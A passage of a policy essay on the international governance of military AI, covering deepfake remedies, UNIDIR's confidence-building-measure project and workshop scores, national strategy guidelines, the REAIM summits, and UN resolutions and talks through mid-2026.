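Anand and Bianco discussed three main remedies and found limits in each. One is detection software, which looks for flaws and inconsistencies such as mismatched earrings or unnatural blinking. But forgers can train their systems to avoid whatever the detectors look for, so there may never be a guaranteed method of detection.

In a provenance system, the publisher attaches three things to the authentic file: a record of where it came from, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits it, and a signature. Software on the viewer's device can then check all three. These checks show who signed a video and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether its content is true. A missing signature doesn't prove that a video is fake, because editing can remove the record and some honest sources need to stay anonymous.

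Regulation has to respect free speech and reach people in other countries. In 2021 most large platforms labelled synthetic content and removed it only if it was deceptive and likely to cause harm. Anand and Bianco pointed out that such rules could easily miss a doctored satellite image, which means little to most users.

*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) reproduces figures from an EU database in which platforms explain their restrictions on content. Platforms filed about 153 million statements on synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. Most concerned removal or demotion, and fewer than 1% concerned labels. But the database probably misses most labelling, since TikTok alone had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, according to Kapwing.

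None of these remedies would do much for a leader with ten minutes to judge whether a video is real. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, Wilde (2025) argues for institutional rather than digital safeguards against deepfakes. One such safeguard would be a direct line between governments, so that each could ask the other whether a reported nuclear alert was real, though this would only help if they believed the answer.

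## Confidence-building measures, shared priorities and national strategies

Anand and Deng hoped their comparison of AI principles would help build trust between states. A government that can read its rivals' AI rules has slightly less reason to assume the worst about them. They also planned to add their findings to UNIDIR's AI Policy Portal.

The portal is an online repository of AI policy documents. It covers all UN member states, as well as various intergovernmental organisations and other initiatives, according to UNIDIR's 2024 policy brief *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*. Yasmin Afina, who drafted the guidelines, took much of the source material from the portal. Readers can also use it to look up individual states' documents, which partly makes up for the lack of state-by-state results in the 2023 brief.

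### What published principles can show

A government's principles are a statement of what it intends to do. A careless government can publish the same principles as easily as a careful one, so a rival learns little from them alone. For example, outsiders can't check whether US forces follow the Pentagon's principles while the number of strikes that Maven has aided stays secret.

Ioana Puscas, who worked with Anand to compare the weapons proposals, later led UNIDIR's project on confidence-building measures (CBMs) for AI. Her 2024 report for the project, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the transparency argument qualified support. National defence strategies can signal that a state wants to avoid accidents and escalation, but by themselves they don't build trust between adversaries, open channels of communication or explain how governments would manage an incident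 involving AI.

Suppose a drone's navigation software fails and the drone crosses into a neighbour's airspace during a crisis. A promise of reliable systems in the other state's principles wouldn't tell the neighbour's officers whether the flight was a mistake. A phone call might, especially if the two armed forces had already agreed how to report a malfunction.

Earlier CBMs mostly dealt with things the other side could see. Thirty-five states agreed in Helsinki in 1975 to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and allow observers, all voluntarily. Later agreements in Stockholm and Vienna added verification and on-site inspections. Inspectors can count tanks, but targeting software is much harder to inspect, and an update could change it soon after they leave. Puscas also doubts that existing measures can serve as templates for AI, though for the broader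 reason that the technology is complex and has uses in many fields.

Publication can still help if the documents are detailed enough. A state that explains who reviews a new weapon and how tells its rivals more than one that promises to obey the law. Anand and Deng's one-line definitions could not capture such detail. Their taxonomy could show that many governments claimed to care about safety, but those claims were probably the part of the governments' documents that told a suspicious neighbour the least.

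### The project on confidence-building measures

The framing paper *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022) set out a two-phase project in which UNIDIR would first map the risks of military AI and then explore measures to reduce them. The first phase ended in 2023 with a list of risks in two groups: those from the technology itself (safety, cybersecurity and human-machine interaction) and those to global security (miscalculation, escalation and proliferation).

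By the time the second phase ended in 2024, the project had widened to include any use of AI relevant to international security. In its framing paper, the project had promised dialogues with many kinds of stakeholders, but the workshop and survey in the 2024 report involved only states.

UNIDIR held the workshop behind closed doors in late May 2024, with delegates from every UN regional group. They considered ten possible measures, which Puscas had broken down into 16 options for carrying them out. The delegates scored each option twice on a scale from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact. These are some of the average scores:

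| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish best practices for testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold unofficial exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military-to-military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles and limits for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
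| Publish general information on how the state conducts legal reviews | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a group of governmental experts on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates expected agreed limits on high-risk uses to have the most impact, but found national strategies easier to accept. Puscas suggests that writing a strategy is politically easier than agreeing to limits, which implies a commitment. Publishing information on legal reviews, one of the more revealing kinds of transparency, was among the less acceptable options. States were more willing to fund training for other countries' reviewers (3.3) than to describe their own reviews.

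Puscas also sees a strong preference for tackling high-risk areas, notably through military-to-military talks. The impact scores support this better than the acceptability scores, on which five other options beat the talks on escalation. The differences are small, and Puscas's account of the survey doesn't say how many delegates voted. In a group of 20, one person changing a score by two points would move the average by 0.1. Puscas calls the results illustrative and says a larger group might have produced different ones.

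The workshop discussion explains the low scores for new institutions. Small delegations don't have enough staff for more meetings, and one participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Delegates also disagreed about where to start. Regional organisations had done well with CBMs for cybersecurity, but some delegates thought that small groups would develop their own understandings of risk, which would be "impossible" to merge later.

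Another obstacle was that states have no agreed definition of AI, but delegates pointed out that states had developed CBMs for outer space without defining a space weapon. The worry that technology will overtake whatever states agree is harder to answer. Critics have often made this complaint about the reporting forms used as CBMs under the Biological Weapons Convention. Anand had studied that treaty's lack of scientific review in 2021.

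Some governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have a different concern. Pakistan, the Non-Aligned Movement and the sponsors of the Roadmap proposal have all said that CBMs must not replace binding rules. The United Kingdom defended CBMs in March 2023, saying that they did not rule out a treaty, that a treaty alone could not meet the need for them, and that states would need them to put a treaty into practice.

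The British are right that a state can support both. But critics are partly worried that a government that dislikes binding rules could point to voluntary measures as evidence that it is already acting. The UK itself put forward only non-binding proposals in the GGE in 2022. Puscas thinks this rivalry may also have affected the survey, because some states might believe a code of conduct would weaken their case for a treaty.

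### Six priorities from the first RAISE meeting

UNIDIR consulted a different group in March 2024, when it held the first Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) at the Bellagio Center in Italy, in partnership with Microsoft. RAISE brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The participants reviewed how armed forces were using AI and identified areas that needed guidance. Afina and Persi Paoli, in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, set out the six areas they chose:

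- Knowledge: states will probably never agree on what terms such as "autonomy" and "control" mean. UNIDIR would therefore keep an up-to-date lexicon of how different states use them, and a list of the risks that concern people in different regions.
- Trust: states need to trust one another, the technology, and the people who build and use it. The recommendations include evidence-based "red lines" and ways of verifying compliance.
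- The human element: people influence a system when they design and test it as well as when they use it. Governments should include the cost of training and oversight in their budgets.
- Data: a system trained on data from one society may misjudge another. Carrying a gun, for example, means different things in different cultures, which matters if software helps to identify targets.
- Life cycle management: armed forces need policies for every stage from design to disposal. Disposal has had little attention, and an army might get rid of an outdated system by passing it to a buyer who knows nothing about its past use.
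- Destabilization: AI could contribute to arms races, disinformation and the spread of weapons. There is no consensus on what drives these effects, but many states share the same fears, which might give them some common ground.

Afina and Persi Paoli don't name the participants or explain how these six areas were chosen. The headings are so broad that few problems with military AI would fall outside them, so the list is more useful as a research programme than as a ranking. Many of the recommendations are for more research or meetings. The brief recommends an "in-depth study" in three of the six areas and asks states, companies and foundations to fund expert discussions.

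The knowledge priority continues the kind of work Anand did, since it would have UNIDIR identify where states agree and disagree. For the trust priority, Afina and Persi Paoli go further and recommend international agreement on technical benchmarks, along with mechanisms to monitor, enforce and verify compliance. These could provide the evidence that published principles lack, but the brief doesn't explain how one state could verify another's military software without seeing its secrets.

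Microsoft was a partner in RAISE and a funder of the programme that wrote the brief. One recommendation in the brief is that states recognize each other's regulations, which would lower the cost of compliance. This may be sensible, but it would also suit a company that sells to many governments.

### Draft guidelines for national strategies

UNIDIR published the guidelines for national strategies after the September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. Afina was the project's principal investigator, and Persi Paoli, Puscas and Samuel Segun of the Global Center on AI Governance reviewed the text. Afina studied existing strategies and drew on four focus groups with state representatives from all five UN regional groups, a consultation with companies, academics and civil society, and conversations with individual experts.

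UNIDIR found that most national AI policies excluded security and defence or barely mentioned them, and that only a handful had a section on the subject. Anand and Deng had found the same shortage the year before. The guidelines cover security as well as defence because governments divide the two differently. Some countries, for instance, treat counter-terrorism as a defence matter, while others treat it as a security matter.

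The procedural part of the guidelines lists 19 steps for developing and adopting a strategy, from setting objectives to reviewing the draft, and 10 more for carrying it out and updating it. The substantive part covers 12 subjects, including data, procurement from foreign governments, legal compliance and emergency planning. UNIDIR says that the guidelines are not prescriptive and that a state shouldn't expect to write a perfect strategy on the first attempt.

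This reassurance is needed because the steps would take a lot of work. They include working groups, regular meetings between agencies, consultations with outside experts, and separate assessments of geopolitics, law, ethics, technical standards and risk. A large defence ministry could probably manage this, but states with no strategy often have the fewest people to write one. In the early steps, a state also defines what it wants to achieve by integrating AI, which leaves less room for Vignard's caution that some problems don't need AI.

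The guidelines present a strategy as a CBM because it tells other countries what a state is aiming for and how it governs the technology. But they let each state decide whether to publish its strategy, and suggest that it could release a public version and keep a fuller one classified. This is realistic, since few armed forces would publish everything, but it weakens the strategy as a CBM because other governments may suspect that a classified version contains the parts that concern them most.

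No known record directly ties Anand to RAISE or to any of these texts, and none of the texts names her as an author or in its acknowledgements. She is connected to them through former colleagues and a shared subject.

### The REAIM summits

Much of this work was aimed at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which governments hold outside the UN. The first took place in The Hague in February 2023, the same month Anand and Deng's brief came out. Its Call to Action recognized national strategies as a key to responsible military AI, as did the Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit in September 2024. Afina and Persi Paoli wrote their brief partly to support preparations for Seoul. According to UNIDIR (2026), the institute advised all three host governments and designed and ran the 2025 regional consultations. It plainly had access to the people drafting the summit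 texts, though particular sentences are hard to trace to its research.

The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, produced the *Pathways to Action*. This text contains the nearest thing to an agreed list of CBMs for military AI. REAIM invites states to take four kinds of voluntary measure:

- share information on national policies, oversight and methods of legal review
- hold joint seminars, exercises and workshops
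- explore visits to facilities or centres of excellence
- consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis

The list resembles the options that delegates discussed in 2024, but it mostly leaves out the one they expected to have the most impact. None of the four measures would have states agree on uses of AI to avoid. Crisis communication would be the most useful in the case of the stray drone, and it has a good precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. But states are asked only to "consider" it. The information-sharing measure applies where "consistent with national security", and it sets no deadline and names no body to receive the information. States have therefore endorsed CBMs for military AI in general terms, but the *Pathways* does not commit any of them to a specific measure.

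The text does not mention nuclear weapons, although they featured heavily in the escalation warnings that Anand and He reported. It also does not list the states that endorsed it, so readers cannot tell from it which states did not, or why.

UNIDIR and the UN human rights office also launched a framework of voluntary guidelines at the summit for companies that make military AI. Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation were among the collaborators. The framework could help governments decide what to ask of suppliers, but it is weak in the way such rules usually are, because it is voluntary and companies helped to write it.

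Historically, CBMs were often agreements between adversaries, so talks between the United States and China may matter more than a text open to everyone. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, run an unofficial dialogue between the two countries on AI and security. UNIDIR staff met the Tsinghua side in A Coruña to exchange good practices on CBMs for military AI.

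### Votes and talks at the United Nations

In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which addressed military AI beyond autonomous weapons. The Secretary-General published a report on the subject in 2025, his first according to Bruun and colleagues. Late that year, the Assembly considered another resolution, which proposed three days of informal talks.

The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution but opposed this one in the First Committee. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also opposed it. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American explanation that the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward global governance. The three-day meeting had no power to decide anything, so such a strong objection suggests that Washington was worried about where the talks might lead.

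The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 in December 2025, by 167 votes to 5. A separate resolution demanded that people keep control and oversight of the command systems for nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. Nuclear-armed states may have objected to the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" or to other parts of the text, so their votes don't necessarily mean that they want machines to make nuclear decisions. Still, the vote shows that governments can disagree over a resolution even when its main principle sounds uncontroversial at an expert conference.

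The informal talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States did not attend. Many participants warned about the speed of combat decisions made with AI. Participants discussed responses including a binding ban on AI in targeting, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but they reached no consensus. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure.

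The American absence complicates the argument over whether CBMs would replace a treaty. Critics feared that major powers would accept voluntary measures to avoid binding ones, but the United States stayed away from talks that covered both. Washington may still prefer voluntary measures that it can shape outside the UN, as it did with its Political Declaration on military AI. But a CBM agreed at the UN without the United States would do little to reassure the countries most worried about American forces.

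Klare reports that most participants thought further consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months working out possible next steps for the Assembly to discuss in the autumn. Under the resolution, UNODA was to give the First Committee a written factual summary of the talks. It is unclear whether the Assembly has since agreed on any follow-up.
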